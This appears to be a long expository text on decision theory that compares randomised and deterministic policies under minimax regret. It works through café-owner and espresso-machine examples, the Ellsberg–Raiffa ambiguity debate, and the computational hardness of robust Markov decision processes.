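Fresh draws can do better than a single lottery. For the espresso machine with unknown wear and service quality, the best lottery between always servicing it and never servicing it has a largest regret of about 0.33, compared with 0.31 for the stationary policy that randomises at every inspection. In the worst scenario where services work, the stationary policy has the same value as a lottery that gives "always service" a weight of 0.53. In the worst scenario where services often fail, the equivalent weight is 0.47. Such a change in the equivalent lottery between scenarios helps the owner here, although it hurts her in the case with two suppliers.

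### What memory adds

In Grand-Clément's example, a process returns to the same state every second period. The version discussed earlier had two scenarios, each with one good action and one bad one. In the full version, the first action leads to the rewarding state with an unknown probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p. The two earlier scenarios are p = 1 and p = 0. If p can also take values between 0 and 1, a single observation no longer identifies the better action.

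Memory then no longer improves the maximin value. When p is 1/2, both actions succeed half the time and every policy has a value of 2.37 with a discount factor of 0.9, so no policy can guarantee more. Tossing a fair coin at each return guarantees this value for every p. This agrees with the general result for s-rectangular uncertainty, because the set of scenarios is now convex. Memory could raise the guaranteed value earlier because the set contained only two points.

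When p = 1/2, regret is zero because no policy could have done better. To cause regret, nature has to make one action better than the other, and the planner can then learn which it is. Every visit is equally informative, since success with one action is as much evidence for it as failure with the other. The planner can therefore choose the action favoured by most of the observations so far, and break ties by following the first observation.

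| Policy | Largest regret if p is 0 or 1 | Largest regret if p is anywhere from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary deterministic | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Fair coin at every return | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Fixed first action, then follow the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fair coin for the first action, then follow the evidence | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Wald's check shows that the last policy is optimal among all policies, including those that randomise at every step. Its regret is largest when p is about 0.21 or 0.79. Under a prior that gives these two values equal probability, following the majority is the best reply, and its expected regret equals the policy's largest regret. Every deterministic policy has a largest regret of at least 0.9, the regret from a wrong first guess. After the first toss the policy needs no more random draws, because the observed outcomes determine every later choice.

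## What the probabilities mean and when the coin toss protects, 1961 to 2020

The probability of 0.6 with which a café owner orders repair a does not measure her confidence that the pump is at fault. Repair a is best if the pump is at fault, but the least favourable prior puts the probability of that at 0.4. The two probabilities can even move in opposite directions. If wrongly ordering b cost 12 instead of 6, her probability of ordering a would rise to 0.75, while the prior probability of a pump fault would fall to 0.25.

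The owner also does not randomise to learn, because she orders only one repair and has no later decision to improve. A gambler with two slot machines, by contrast, may play the one that looks worse to find out more about it.

The toss helps the owner because it gives her some chance of ordering the right repair whichever part has failed. Unlike a player in matching pennies, she has no opponent who would exploit her choice if the toss didn't hide it.

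### Expected and realised regret

The guarantee of 2.4 holds before the toss, but not after it.

| Fault | Regret if the toss gives a (probability 0.6) | Regret if the toss gives b (probability 0.4) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Valve | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |

After the toss picks a, her regret can be as high as 4, and after it picks b, as high as 6. These worst cases average 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8, more than the 4 she risks by ordering a outright. The toss therefore looks better than ordering a outright if she averages over its results before finding the worst scenario, but worse if she finds the worst scenario for each result before averaging.

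An owner may accept the first calculation but mind large regrets more than in proportion to their size. She might then minimise the largest expected square of her regret. The expected square is 36(1 − p) for a pump fault and 16p for a valve fault, and the two are equal at p = 9/13, or about 0.69. Their common value is about 11.1, compared with 16 for ordering a outright. She therefore still randomises, but orders a more often than in the first calculation. She also randomises under any higher power, though the probability of ordering a approaches 1 as the power grows. An owner who cares only about the largest regret that can occur orders a without a toss.

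An organisation that makes many such decisions, with a separate toss for each, can expect its average realised regret to be close to 2.4, but the owner of a single machine cannot rely on this average.

### What nature knows

The value of the toss also depends on what nature knows when it settles the scenario.

| What nature knows | Owner's best choice | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the probabilities nor the result of the toss | a with probability 0.6 | 2.4 |
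| The probabilities, but not the result | a with probability 0.6 | 2.4 |
| The result | a outright | 4 |

In the first case, nature's best strategy is to draw the scenario from the least favourable prior. The second case is the game that defines minimax regret. Knowing the probabilities does not help nature here, because the owner's expected regret is the same in both scenarios. The minimax theorem guarantees that the first two cases have the same value in any finite problem. In the third case, the opponent sees the toss before setting the payoffs, so the owner gains nothing by randomising.

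Some real opponents belong to the second case. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, review games in which a leader acts and a follower responds. The leader can gain from randomising if the follower observes only the probabilities of the leader's decisions. Such games have many applications in security. For example, a burglar who has watched a guard for months may know how often the guard takes each route but not which one the guard will take tonight.

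A coin toss also protects when the scenario is determined after the toss, provided the result doesn't affect the scenario. If the owner tosses a coin on Monday for a decision whose payoff depends on Tuesday's weather, the toss protects her as well as it would against a fault that already exists, because the coin doesn't affect the weather.

### Raiffa's reply to Ellsberg

Decision theorists have argued since 1961 about whether a coin toss can remove this kind of uncertainty. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. The mixture is unknown in the first urn and 50 of each in the second. A bet on a colour pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn has that colour. Many people are indifferent between the colours in either urn but prefer to bet on the second urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of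 drawing red from the first urn can explain this, because red and black would both need a probability below 1/2. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Maximin value is an extreme form of it, because it judges a bet by its worst-case expected payoff, which is 0 for either colour in the first urn and 1/2 in the second.

Howard Raiffa replied in the same year that a fair coin makes the two urns equivalent. Someone who bets on red after heads and black after tails wins with probability 1/2 whatever the ball's colour, and so has no reason to pay more for a bet on the second urn. The argument for randomising between the two repairs has the same form.

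In *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, Saito (2014) identifies three problems with Raiffa's argument. The argument works only if the person believes the toss removes the uncertainty. It also requires a free choice of colour, whereas Ellsberg asked people to compare red in one urn with red in the other. Finally, the person must accept the result of the toss, which may be hard for someone who slightly prefers red and gets tails.

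The first problem is the order in which a person evaluates the coin and the ball. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, consider a bet that pays $10 for heads and red or for tails and black, and nothing otherwise. If the person considers the ball first, each colour leaves an even chance of $10. If the person considers the coin first, heads leaves a bet on red and tails leaves a bet on black, both with unknown odds.

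Suppose someone is wary enough to give red and black a weight of 0.3 each, instead of weights that add up to 1. If they consider the ball first, the bet is worth $5, because its expected payoff is $5 whichever colour is drawn. If they consider the coin first, the bet is worth only $3, the value of a bet on one colour.

Most theories of ambiguity aversion use a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, showed that the choice of framework matters for people whose weights need not add up to 1, as in the example. In the Anscombe–Aumann framework, such people may strictly prefer to randomise. In a framework like Savage's, which treats the coin and the ball together as one uncertain state, they are indifferent to randomising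 unless they strictly prefer one of two randomising devices that have the same probabilities. That framework treats "the coin and the ball match" as an event like any other, so a person need not give it the weight of a fair coin toss.

Monet and Vergopoulos regard the two orders as equally plausible and find it hard to think of a general argument for either. For the café owner, however, there is such an argument if she considers the toss independent of the fault. Let q be the probability of a pump fault. If she orders a with probability 0.6, her expected regret is

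0.4 × 6q + 0.6 × 4(1 − q) = 2.4

for every q, whichever she learns first. The coin-first calculation gives 4.8 because it uses q = 0 after the toss picks a and q = 1 after it picks b. It thus lets the probability of a fault depend on the toss, as if nature had seen the result. Someone who believes that the coin and the fault are independent has no reason to allow this.

Saito suggests that taking the coin first makes more sense if the draw from the urn comes after the toss. A later draw is not enough, however, because a ball drawn by someone who has not seen the coin still matches it half the time. Taking the coin first is appropriate if the person drawing the ball could cheat, or if the bettor will reconsider the bet once the coin has landed.

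### Partial protection

Saito's own model allows a person to be unsure whether the toss works. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 measures the belief that it removes the uncertainty. The person chooses the probabilities ρ(f) of the available options f to maximise

δ·u(Σ ρ(f)f) + (1 − δ)·Σ ρ(f)u(f),

where u is the lowest expected payoff over a set of priors. The first term averages the options' payoffs in each scenario before taking the worst case. The second takes the worst case of each option separately and then averages. Raiffa's argument corresponds to δ = 1.

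With the two repairs and maximin value, ordering a with probability 0.2 guarantees 5.2 if the toss works. If it doesn't, the separate worst cases average 3.6. Ordering b guarantees 4 either way, so the owner randomises only if 5.2δ + 3.6(1 − δ) exceeds 4, that is, if δ is above 1/4. Under the same formula, the toss has a regret of 2.4δ + 4.8(1 − δ) and ordering a outright has a regret of 4. She therefore randomises if the first figure is below 4, which requires δ to be above 1/3. In both cases, an owner who randomises at all uses the same probabilities as one who is certain that the toss works.

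*Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) divides nature's choice into two stages. The decision maker believes that nature has already selected a set of priors from a collection of such sets and will select one prior from that set after she moves. Randomising protects her against the first selection but not the second.

For example, suppose the share of red balls in an urn is either between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. Nature has already chosen the range but will choose the exact share after seeing which colour she bets on. A bet on either colour alone wins with probability 0.2 in the worst case. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to choose the colour and the range is 0.6 to 0.8. In the worst case, a bet on red wins with probability 0.6 and a bet on black with probability 0.2, which average to 0.4. The other range gives the same result. The toss raises her guarantee from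 0.2 to 0.4, but not to the 0.5 implied by Raiffa's argument. If every set contained a single prior, the toss would guarantee the full 0.5, and if there were only one set, it would not help at all. A machine that has already broken down is an example of the first case.

In experiments, people who dislike ambiguity do not reliably choose to randomise. Dominiak and Schnedler, in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomization*, found no positive association between ambiguity aversion and a preference for randomising, and a number of their ambiguity-averse subjects seemed to dislike randomising. Many experiments also introduce randomisation themselves, because they ask several questions and pay for one at random. A subject who bets on red in one question and black in another already has Raiffa's hedge. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about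 half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the whole experiment as a single problem in this way, and the rest treated each question separately.

These choices are weak evidence of what people would endorse after reflection. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, report that their subjects behaved as they did partly because they did not fully understand the problem. Further clarification moved their choices towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models.

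### Which criteria reward a random decision

Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann asked when a random decision can reduce risk for someone who faces no opponent and can compute the best decision. They distinguished problems with known probabilities from those with ambiguous probabilities.

In their example with known probabilities, a manager must choose one of five projects. Each project is equally likely to have a low or a high value, in millions of dollars. The manager measures risk by the mean semi-variance, which is the expected squared shortfall below the expected value, minus the expected value itself, so a lower number is better.

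| Project | Low value | High value | Mean | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | −0.53 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | 1.13 |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | 3.30 |

Project 2 is the best single choice, but drawing project 1 with probability 0.81 and project 4 with probability 0.19 lowers the risk to −0.69. The draw helps because the risk measure calculates shortfalls from the mean of the whole lottery. Project 4's low value is about 2.75 below that project's own mean but only about 1.02 below the lottery's mean.

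This may not be a good reason to randomise, because the mean semi-variance can rank a plainly worse option higher. For example, it ranks a certain payoff of 0 above an even chance of 0 or 6, which has a mean of 3 but an expected squared shortfall below the mean of 4.5. But a related measure, the mean semi-deviation, can also favour randomising, and with a moderate weight on the deviation it never ranks a plainly worse option higher.

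Delage and colleagues give two sufficient conditions under which randomising gains nothing when the probabilities are known.

- The measure of risk and the set of available decisions are both convex. The manager could then divide the money between projects, and under a convex measure a portfolio is never riskier than a lottery with the same weights.
- The measure is mixture-quasiconcave, meaning that a lottery between two options is never less risky than both of them. This condition works even if the manager has to choose a single project.

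The second condition holds for expected utility, for the variance-based measure that investors commonly use, and for conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in a given share of the worst cases. Under conditional value-at-risk, a toss can even score worse than either option alone. Suppose one option loses 1 for certain and the other loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. The average loss in the worst half of cases is 1 for each option but 1.25 for a fair toss between them.

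The result changes when the probabilities are ambiguous. Delage and colleagues consider risk measures that evaluate a decision under the worst distribution in a set. Under these measures, adding a certain gain lowers the risk by the same amount, and a plain improvement never ranks as worse. If such a measure also meets a mild continuity condition, a random decision is strictly better than every deterministic one in at least one problem. The theorem does not guarantee a gain in every problem, and its proof relies on a set of decisions that the planner cannot blend and a quantity whose distribution is completely unknown.

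The proof uses an urn with balls of K colours in unknown proportions. The player names a colour before a ball is drawn, loses $1 if the ball has that colour and wins $1 otherwise. A player who names a fixed colour is certain to lose in the worst case, where every ball has that colour. A player who picks the colour uniformly at random loses with probability 1/K whatever the urn contains. With enough colours, any measure that meets the conditions rates this small chance of a loss as better than a certain loss.

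The largest possible loss is the only measure in the paper that fails the continuity condition. The player may still lose $1 however many colours there are, so the draw has no benefit under a measure that ignores how unlikely that loss is. Randomising likewise does not help an owner who looks only at her largest realised regret.

A second version of the five-project example adds ambiguity. The chances of the low values may rise, and the manager maximises the worst-case expected value. The total increase is capped, so it cannot spoil every project at once. The best single project guarantees an expected value of $0.50 million, while drawing projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47, 30 and 23 per cent guarantees $1.48 million. With these probabilities, spoiling any one of the three lowers the expected value by about the same amount.

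### Keeping to the result of the toss

If the toss comes up b and the café owner applies minimax regret again, she will prefer to order a, because the largest regret is 6 for b and 4 for a. If it comes up a, her largest regret is 4, and tossing again would restore the guarantee of 2.4. After either result, she has the same reason to toss again as she had to toss in the first place. If she always overrides b, her policy is to order a, and she loses the guarantee of 2.4.

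Delage and colleagues notice the same difficulty in the project example. If the draw picks project 1 (risk −0.52) or project 4 (risk 1.13), the manager would then prefer project 2. Saito cites Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey's result that an agent whose later preferences always agree with the original plan has no preference for randomising. The gain from a toss therefore depends on being able to commit to its result.

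A Bayesian with the least favourable prior is indifferent between a and b, so she has no reason to go against the coin toss, but also no reason to toss the coin in the first place. Saito also reports a related argument by Kuzmics that an agent behaves as if neutral towards ambiguity if she can randomise privately, keeps to the result and believes that the toss works. An observer who sees only whether the owner orders a or b cannot tell the owner from a Bayesian with this prior.

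In a problem with several decisions, solving the problem again midway can produce a choice that contradicts the original plan, even if the coin is not tossed again. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) studies choices that depend on the available opportunities because people anticipate regret. It separates two sources of inconsistency, new information and changing opportunities.

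With a free test that indicates the right fault nine times out of ten, the best plan is to follow the test, except for a small chance of ordering a when it indicates the valve. This plan's largest expected regret is 4/7. If the owner instead solves the problem afresh after seeing the result, both faults are still possible and she has no prior to update, so she orders a with probability 0.6 whatever the test indicates. Her largest expected regret is then 2.4, the same as without the test.

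Changing opportunities cause a different problem. Suppose the owner can order repair c only today. It pays 0 for a pump fault and 9 for a valve fault. If she waits, she can order a or b tomorrow. An owner who may not randomise plans to wait and order b, with a largest regret of 6. If she drops c from the comparison tomorrow because it is no longer available, she orders a instead, just as her choice reversed when the list of repairs changed.

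In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Halpern and Leung (2015) consider whether the menu should include forgone opportunities, such as c in the example. They find the answer unclear, but use regret about such opportunities to explain some common patterns of behaviour. For menus that include them, they characterise when a form of consistency over time is guaranteed. In the example, an owner who is not allowed to randomise and who keeps c in the comparison still orders b tomorrow, as planned.

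If she may randomise, keeping c in the comparison is not enough to make her follow her original plan. The best plan is to order c today with probability 7/17 and otherwise order a tomorrow. If the draw comes out as waiting and she solves the problem again tomorrow, she randomises between a and b, ordering a with probability 0.6 if she leaves c out of the comparison and 0.3 if she includes it. The original plan did not need b, because the chance of ordering c already protected her against a valve fault. By tomorrow that protection is gone, so she uses b to replace it.

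An owner who expects to re-solve the problem can adjust today's draw accordingly. Throughout the table, regret is measured against all three repairs.

| What happens tomorrow | Probability of ordering c today | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the plan | 7/17 | 4.12 |
| She re-solves without c, unexpectedly | 7/17 | 5.53 |
| She re-solves with c, unexpectedly | 7/17 | 6.59 |
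| She re-solves without c, as she foresaw | 3/13 | 4.15 |
| She re-solves with c, as she foresaw | 0 | 4.20 |

If she re-solves the problem with c in the comparison and had not expected to, her regret is larger than the 6 she could have had without randomising. Foreseeing the change removes most of the damage in this example. Hayashi also considers this kind of solution, in which a planner treats future inconsistency as a constraint on today's choice.

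Defenders of minimax regret can reply that the owner should fix the whole plan in advance and carry it out. A complete plan already specifies what to do after each test result and each draw, so it accounts for whatever she learns from them. The least favourable prior supports this reply, because if she updates it by Bayes' rule as the plan unfolds, every action that the plan may require next remains a best choice. After a test that indicates the valve, the two repairs are equally good, so she has no reason to depart from the planned probabilities. After a draw that selects waiting, a is slightly better than b, and a is the repair the plan requires.

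The reply applies only to possibilities included in the plan. If a mechanic finds that the fault may lie in the heating element, which was not among the original scenarios, the old guarantee no longer applies and the owner has good reason to solve the problem again.

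## What is lost by requiring a deterministic policy, 2014 to 2026

An organisation that cannot rely on its staff to follow the result of a random draw may allow only deterministic policies. It then has to accept a higher maximum regret. With few scenarios, the increase has a simple upper bound, but finding the best deterministic policy is often harder than finding the best randomised one.

### The limit for a list of scenarios

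The café owner's largest regret is 4 from ordering repair a outright and 2.4 from the best toss, so forbidding the toss multiplies it by 5/3. With only two options and two scenarios, suppose each option is best in a different scenario, and in the other scenario one option has a regret of D and the other a regret of E. The factor is then 1 + min(D, E)/max(D, E), which is never more than 2.

With n scenarios, some deterministic policy has a largest regret of at most nδ, where δ is the largest expected regret of the best lottery over complete deterministic policies. By the counting argument for linear programmes, some optimal lottery uses at most n policies, so at least one of them has a weight w of 1/n or more. If this policy has regret R in a given scenario, it contributes wR to the lottery's expected regret there. The other policies cannot offset this contribution, because regret is never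 negative. So in every scenario wR is at most δ, and R is at most δ/w, which is at most nδ.

Some problems reach this limit. Suppose the espresso machine has one of n faults, and the owner can buy one of n repair kits. Kit i lacks only the part for fault i, so its regret is 1 if the machine has that fault and 0 otherwise. Any single kit has a maximum regret of 1, but choosing a kit uniformly at random gives an expected regret of 1/n whatever the fault. With ten faults, requiring a deterministic choice therefore makes the maximum expected regret ten times as large.

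A planner can find a deterministic policy within the limit without knowing the optimal lottery. She gives each scenario probability 1/n and finds the deterministic policy with the lowest average regret. The optimal lottery's average regret is at most δ, so this policy's average is too. Its regrets over the n scenarios therefore add up to at most nδ, so none of them can exceed nδ. When only the rewards are uncertain, she can find this policy by solving one ordinary decision process with the average rewards.

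The limit applies to comparisons between a lottery and the complete policies in it. When the transition probabilities differ between scenarios, it does not cover a stationary policy that randomises again at each decision. Suppose the café's storeroom is locked and the owner has two keys, only one of which fits. She tries one key each morning, and opening the door is worth 1. A stationary deterministic policy tries the same key every morning, so its largest regret is 1. A policy that picks a key at random each morning has value 1/(2 − γ) and regret (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/11 when γ is 0.9. At that γ, forbidding randomisation multiplies the largest regret by 11, even with only two scenarios, and the factor grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

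If the owner remembers which key she tried, she can switch keys on the second morning. Her largest regret is then 0.1 without randomising and 0.05 if she tosses a coin to choose the first key, again a factor of 2. A ban on randomising can raise the largest regret far more when the policy has no memory.

### Many small decisions

A planner with many small decisions can often hedge without randomising. Suppose a shop owner has to place 101 pastry orders before she learns whether her customers want sweet or savoury pastries. Each order is worth 1 if it matches their taste and 0 otherwise. With a single order, tossing a coin would halve her largest expected regret from 1 to 1/2. With 101 orders, she can make 51 sweet and 50 savoury, which gives a largest regret of 51. Under the best randomised policy, she splits 100 orders evenly and tosses a coin for the last, which lowers her largest expected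 regret to 50.5.

With known transitions and k reward scenarios, some optimal policy randomises in at most k − 1 states. Suppose that changing the action in one state never changes a policy's value by more than ε in any scenario. Fixing an action in each of the randomised states then gives a deterministic policy whose largest regret is at most (k − 1)ε higher.

Finding the best deterministic policy can be hard even when the loss is small. If the pastry orders differ in size, the owner has to divide them into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with exactly equal totals is NP-complete. The best deterministic policy is therefore NP-hard to find even with only two reward scenarios, although a linear programme quickly finds the best randomised one.

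### Routes, items and independent ranges

Mastin and colleagues explain why randomising makes computation easier in combinatorial problems, where the planner chooses a set of items, such as the roads in a route. The expected cost of a lottery over sets depends only on each item's probability of being included. One linear programme finds the best probabilities, and another finds a lottery that produces them. Both may have enormously many constraints, but a method that solves the problem with known costs can find any constraint that a proposed solution breaks. If the planner has to choose a single set, every probability must be 0 or 1, which makes most of these problems NP-hard.

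They also prove that with k scenarios the best single solution has at most k times the regret of the best lottery, and that no smaller factor holds in every case. When each item's cost varies independently within its own range, the factor is at most 2, however many items there are. For example, if two roads can each cost anything from 0 to 1, the largest regret is 1 for choosing either road and 1/2 for tossing a fair coin between them.

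The planner can stay within these factors by solving one problem with known costs. With a list of scenarios she uses each item's average cost, and with independent ranges she uses the midpoints. Earlier researchers had shown that these solutions are within a factor of k of the best single solution for scenarios and 2 for ranges. Mastin and colleagues gave new proofs and showed that no approximation method based on their linear programmes can guarantee a factor better than 2 for ranges.

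The factor of 2 also holds for decision processes with known transitions and an independent range for each reward, by a similar derivation. Let m(s,a) be the midpoint of a reward's range and h(s,a) half its width. If a policy has occupancy measure f and the benchmark has occupancy measure g, the largest possible shortfall of f against g is

L(f,g) = Σ m(s,a)·[ g(s,a) − f(s,a) ] + Σ h(s,a)·|g(s,a) − f(s,a)|,

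because nature raises each reward that the benchmark collects more often and lowers each reward that the policy collects more often.

Let f* be the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy that is optimal for the midpoint rewards, and let f be that of any other policy, randomised or not. Each difference |g − f*| is at most |g − f| + |f − f*|. The midpoint terms add up in the same way, so

L(f*,g) ≤ L(f,g) + L(f*,f).

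The last term, L(f*,f), is at most L(f,f*). The two have the same second sum, and the first sum in L(f*,f) is zero or negative because no policy beats f* at the midpoints. Both L(f,g) and L(f,f*) are shortfalls of f, so neither exceeds the largest regret of f. The largest regret of f* is therefore at most twice that of the best randomised policy.

The espresso machine reaches this factor of 2 when a worn machine may earn anything from 1 to 7. Always servicing it and never servicing it are both optimal at the midpoint of 4, and the largest regret of each is twice the minimax regret. With known transitions and independent reward ranges, a planner can thus quickly find a deterministic policy whose largest regret is within a factor of 2 of the optimum, although computing a policy's exact largest regret is NP-hard.

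### Taking the likeliest action

Computing the best randomised policy and then always taking its most probable action in each state can give a policy far from the best deterministic one. Alizadeh, Traversi and Osmani (2021) found both theoretical and experimental cases of this in *Deterministic policies based on maximum regrets in MDPs with imprecise rewards*. They therefore developed an exact method for finding the best deterministic policy, the first for uncertain rewards as far as they knew. They preferred deterministic policies because users can easily interpret a rule that gives one choice in each state.

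The shortcut can fail when the best deterministic policy uses an action that the randomised optimum never takes. A third repair that pays 7 for a pump fault and 3 for a valve fault would be the café owner's best single choice, but the optimal toss would still use only a and b, and its most likely action would be a.

That repair is not the best choice in either scenario, so a planner who considered only the best policy for each scenario would miss it too. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017), which concerns an agent that must honour a commitment, makes a similar point about searching only among policies that are optimal in some scenario. It also notes that there may be no deterministic minimax-regret policy, even when every action has a deterministic outcome in each scenario.

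In repeated decisions, the most likely action can belong to a policy that has a small weight in the equivalent lottery. Suppose the café owner has a market stall and decides each season whether to keep it or give it up for good. The stall either earns 1 every season or loses 4 every season, and the discount factor is 0.9. She must choose her policy before she sees the accounts.

| Policy | Regret if the stall earns 1 | Regret if it loses 4 | Largest regret |
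|---|---|---|---|
| Give it up at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep it for ever | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Keep it each season with probability 5/7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The randomised policy in the last row is optimal. It keeps the stall with probability 5/7 each season, yet has the same expected value as a lottery that gives "keep it for ever" a weight of only 0.2. The probability is much higher than the weight because an owner who keeps the stall must decide again every season, whereas giving it up is final. An owner who always takes the more likely action keeps the stall for ever, with a largest regret of 40. The best deterministic policy has a largest regret of 10, only slightly more than the randomised optimum.

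She can avoid this mistake by converting the randomised policy into a lottery over complete policies and choosing the one with the largest weight. Here that policy is to give up the stall at once. With known transitions and n reward scenarios, a lottery over at most n policies always exists, and the policy with the largest weight in it is within the n-fold limit.

### Searching for the best deterministic policy

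Lutz and colleagues prove that finding the best stationary deterministic policy is NP-hard when the transition probabilities also differ between scenarios. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a standard logical problem that asks whether a set of variables can be made true or false so that every clause on a list is satisfied. Each clause has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and is satisfied if at least one part holds.

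The decision process has one state for each variable and one scenario for each clause. In each state, the policy sets that variable to true or false. If the setting satisfies the scenario's clause, the process ends with a reward of 1. Otherwise, it moves on to the next variable. A policy that satisfies every clause has no regret in any scenario, but it exists only if the logical problem has a solution. With discounting, the reward must grow with the number of steps so that it is always worth 1 at the start. Lutz and colleagues omit this adjustment.

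In the same process, with three variables and all eight possible clauses, each way of setting the variables breaks exactly one clause. Every deterministic policy therefore has a regret of 1 in one of the eight scenarios, while tossing a fair coin in each state gives a regret of 1/8 in all of them. Forbidding randomisation multiplies the largest regret by eight, the most the n-fold limit allows, even though the policy makes only three yes-or-no decisions.

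However, randomising does not make this problem easy to solve. A randomised policy has zero regret in every scenario only if every deterministic policy it might draw also has zero regret in every scenario. Deciding whether a randomised policy can achieve this is therefore as hard as deciding whether a deterministic one can. The fast linear programme for a list of scenarios requires the transitions to be the same in all of them.

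Lutz and colleagues developed KAPS, a branch-and-bound algorithm. It repeatedly divides the set of policies into smaller groups, for example those that service a worn machine and those that do not. For each scenario, it finds the policy in the group with the lowest regret. No policy in the group can do better in that scenario, so the highest of these regrets is a lower bound on the maximum regret of any policy in the group. KAPS discards the group if this bound is no lower than the maximum regret of the best policy found so far.

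The researchers compared KAPS with other methods on 13 problems, allowing each method five minutes per problem. These are the largest regrets that four of the methods achieved on six of the problems.

| Problem | Scenarios | Best policy for the average model | Best of the policies optimal in one scenario | Mixed-integer programme | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 6 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
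| Cliff walking | 5 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Maintenance, small | 18 | 580 | 555 | 555 | 555 |
| Disaster rescue | 12 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Frozen lake, 4 by 4 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | 6 | 35.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine of the 13 problems, including all six in the table, while the mixed-integer programme proved optimality on three. KAPS had the lowest or joint-lowest regret on 11 problems, and on the other two the programme's regret was lower by only 0.01. The average model did badly on several problems. The n-fold guarantee for average rewards does not cover it, because averaging transition probabilities does not average the values of policies. On the rescue, taxi and cliff problems, the best deterministic policy was a compromise that beat every scenario-specific policy in the comparison.

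None of these methods randomises. Lutz and colleagues achieved low regret with small sets of deterministic policies, but their planner learns the scenario before choosing from the set. Their result therefore does not show that the restriction to deterministic policies is mild for a planner who has to commit to one policy.

Results for the frozen lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid with hidden holes, suggest that the loss from requiring a deterministic policy is not always mild. On the smallest grid, the best single deterministic policy has a largest regret of 1.00. However, there are two deterministic policies of which at least one has no regret in each scenario. In the standard game, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so no regret can exceed 1. If the test problem keeps that reward, choosing between the two policies with equal probability gives a largest regret of at most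 1/2. Randomising would then at least halve the largest regret, even if the planner learns nothing about the holes beforehand.

### How hard the exact problems are

Engelen and colleagues studied stationary policies when the transition probabilities can take a continuous range of values. They asked how hard it is to decide whether a policy's largest regret is at most a given number t.

| Question | Parameters independent for each state-action pair | Parameters may depend on one another |
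|---|---|---|
| Does this particular policy achieve t? | coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Can some randomised policy achieve t? | NP-hard and coNP-hard | ∀ℝ-hard |
| Can some deterministic policy achieve t? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the process has no loops | At least as hard |

A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula like those in 3-SAT has no solution. One bad scenario shows that a policy fails, but there may be no short proof that it succeeds in every scenario. ∀ℝ is the class of problems that amount to checking whether a statement about polynomials is true for all real numbers. Such problems arise here because a policy's value can involve products of several unknown probabilities.

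A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem involves deciding whether some choice works against every reply. Here the choice is a deterministic policy, and the reply is a scenario together with a better policy for it. Most complexity theorists believe that no mixed-integer programme of manageable size can express every such problem. Every problem in the table can be solved exactly with a manageable amount of memory, but doing so may take an impractical amount of time.

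Engelen and colleagues point out that neither result implies the other, so the table does not show that deterministic policies are harder to find than randomised ones in general. In the proof for deterministic policies, the planner can choose freely at several states, where a randomised policy might mix actions and do better than every deterministic one.

The hardness proof for randomised policies requires a different construction, in which the planner sets n variables to true or false and nature checks the settings against a formula. A randomised policy can spread its probability over all 2ⁿ possible settings, but at least one setting must have a probability of 2⁻ⁿ or more. If the formula has no solution, that setting violates it, so nature can detect a violation with at least that probability. The difference in regret between formulas with and without a solution may therefore be tiny. The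 proof shows that the exact minimum is hard to find, but it does not rule out a fast method that comes close to it.

### Preparing several policies

If the planner will learn the scenario before acting, she can prepare several deterministic policies and choose among them then. Lutz and colleagues designed KAPS mainly for this setting. A rescue team, for instance, may train for several layouts of a disaster area and learn the true one from an on-site assessment just before it starts. The team cannot train for every layout, so the planner looks for k policies that minimise the largest regret when the team uses the best one for each scenario. KAPS searches over ways of dividing the scenarios into k groups and finds one policy for each group.

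On every benchmark, regret fell most when a second policy was added. This eliminated regret for power management and the small frozen lake, and reduced it substantially on the other problems. Lutz and colleagues allowed only stationary policies because a policy with memory could identify the scenario during use and then behave like several policies in one.

A planner who learns the scenario before choosing from such a set can do at least as well as by randomising, if the set contains every policy that an optimal lottery uses. In each scenario, the lottery's expected regret is an average of these policies' regrets, so at least one policy has a regret no higher than that average. If the café owner can have the machine opened before she orders, having both repairs available lowers her largest regret from 2.4 to zero.

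A prepared set can also help when randomising does not. For Engelen and colleagues' actuator, the single calibration 1/2 has a largest regret of 1/4, and no random calibration does better. If the calibrations 0, 1/2 and 1 are available and the slip is known when choosing among them, the largest regret falls to 1/16. With five evenly spaced calibrations, it falls to 1/64.

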